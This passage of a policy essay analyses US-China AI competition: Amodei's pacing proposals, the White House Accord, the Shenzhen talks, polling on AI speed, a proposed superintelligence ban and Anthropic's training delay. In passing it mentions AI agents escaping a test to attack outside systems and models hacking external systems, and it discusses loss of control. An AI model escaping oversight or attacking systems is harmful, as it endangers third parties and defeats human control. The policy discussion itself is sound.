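The charge of containment has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In his essay, he asked Washington to tighten chip export controls and crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories. In November he restated his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". An official in Beijing could fairly say that the invitation to slow down came from someone who wanted to hold China back regardless.

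Beijing, too, would see equal restraint as unequal. If both countries halved their speed, the gap between their best models would stay the same, but China would take 12 months instead of six to reach America's current level.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. A believable threat would make an agreement more attractive than having none. It would also seem to confirm what the Global Times was telling its readers, and it might give China another reason to build its own chips, as the 2022 controls may have done. The threat would probably work better if the agreement offered China a route to catching up, or at least a share of the benefits.

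### Countries outside the contest

Most countries have no frontier laboratory and no part in these negotiations. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, published in *Time*, Vashistha (2026) complained that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A lead for the democracies does not resolve this complaint, because people in Kenya or Indonesia cannot vote out an American government whose AI policy harms them.

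In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the researcher Muhammad Amir looks for something such countries could do. He doubts that the great powers will agree to a slowdown, even a conditional one at the frontier, because Washington would not accept a freeze it couldn't verify and Beijing would not pause while American companies were ahead. He thinks nuclear arms control offers good ideas for AI, such as red lines and crisis channels, but little help with enforcement, because inspectors can examine centrifuges, while the data, algorithms and talent behind AI are spread around the world.

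He proposes restraints that would benefit each country even if its rival ignored them. A human would have to authorise any use of lethal force, because an army whose systems can escalate on their own endangers itself first. Major powers would also keep a direct line to each other for crises in which automated systems raise an alarm. Countries such as Australia could draft the wording, so that neither Washington nor Beijing would appear to give in to the other.

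Amir is more convincing about the crisis line than about human control of weapons, since no government wants to start a war by mistake. If autonomous weapons react faster than people can, a country that keeps humans in charge may lose a battle to one that doesn't, so governments would have a reason to break a rule requiring human control. The executives had asked in September for AI development to slow down, and neither measure does that.

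### What the two governments put in writing

Bessent was to lead the American delegation at the September talks on AI with China. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the loss of control of AI models and how both sides might moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), a commentary from the Atlantic Council, another think tank, adds in the rest of its title that the two leaders should not be ruled out either.

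Later that month Trump hosted Xi on a state visit. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his second essay. The July break-in shows why such a channel might be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital or power company, officials in Beijing might think the American government was responsible. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the company running the test had noticed what its agents were doing.

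On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers frontier AI in general. Its title is misleading because Trump ordered the federal government that same day to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

The Accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These include monitoring within the company, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so a company can break it without legal penalty. The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety,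 while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

The Accord resembles the first of Amodei's three steps. It helps with the worry that a careful company will lose to careless competitors, at least among those that signed, but lets each company decide how fast to go. A news report that same day gave a reason to doubt self-policing. Basu recounts that, halfway through a speech by Altman, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

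Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

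| Occasion | What the parties published or announced | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| State visit, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary | That the Accord is "morally binding" |
| Shenzhen talks, November | China's account: AI "always under human control" | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions made with AI |

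Bessent's version would go further than any commitment the two countries had published. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts. A rule for all military decisions would also cover drones, targeting and cyberattacks. When a promise that broad is missing from the written record, each side can later deny having made it or say it meant something narrower.

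China's phrase is also broad. It could mean keeping weapons under human command, preventing AI from escaping its makers, or maintaining the Party's control over what AI tells people. But because the Chinese government published it, other governments can quote it and ask what it requires.

The diplomacy contradicts the claim that Beijing refuses to discuss AI safety at all, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would keep going if America slowed down. Neither government has agreed or offered to slow down, and both can operate a hotline while racing.

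### What voters say when China comes up

In polls, American voters support the race argument less than its popularity in Washington might suggest. *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* (Time, 2024) describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger safety rules. The institute asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach. In another question, 23% wanted America to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Half preferred to use America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing.

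The wording probably raised support for caution. The first question described caution as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against America, which appeals to people who worry about China as well as those who worry about AI. But Gallup got a similar result in 2025 when it polled Americans for a sponsor with rather different views, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred maximum speed with fewer rules.

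By October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

These answers show that many people would accept a slower pace in exchange for safety, but not how many would accept a Chinese lead. Pollsters would learn more by giving respondents an estimate of the American lead, telling them how much of it a policy would use up, and asking whether the added safety was worth it. Someone could favour a three-month delay and oppose a three-year one without contradiction.

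### A proposed ban and a six-week delay

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

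The race argument applies directly to this proposal. Congress cannot bind Chinese companies, so unless other governments joined in, the law would stop frontier development in the United States but not in China. People who expect superintelligence to escape anyone's control may accept that, since at least America would not be the country that built it, but those who think humans can probably control it will see the law as giving up the American lead for no benefit.

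In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. This ban is closer to what Amodei wants and would leave companies free to develop AI in other ways. The United States might still lose a lot by adopting it, because a short lead is most likely to become permanent through self-improvement. A US ban would remove that danger only if China had one too.

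In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still opposes a halt but now proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, which conflicts with the 2025 attempts to cancel state rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

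Amodei responds to the objection about China by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this answer but not with Anthropic's wider strategy. Anthropic hopes that its safety practices will spread to competitors. Amodei admits that this works best if the company is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best practices so far are woefully inadequate, so spreading them does not make up for the added speed.

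Amodei also announced that Anthropic would slow down a little on its own. It delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

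This goes beyond the conditional promises Anthropic made in February. It also counts against Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would actually slow down, although a six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of its length. The effect is probably so small because OpenAI, Google and others keep training, and Anthropic's own researchers can still test ideas at a smaller scale. If the delay set the American frontier back by three days, it would use up less than 2% of a half-year lead. A joint delay by all the leading American companies would have given them much more time for safety work, but it would also have put much more of the national lead at risk.
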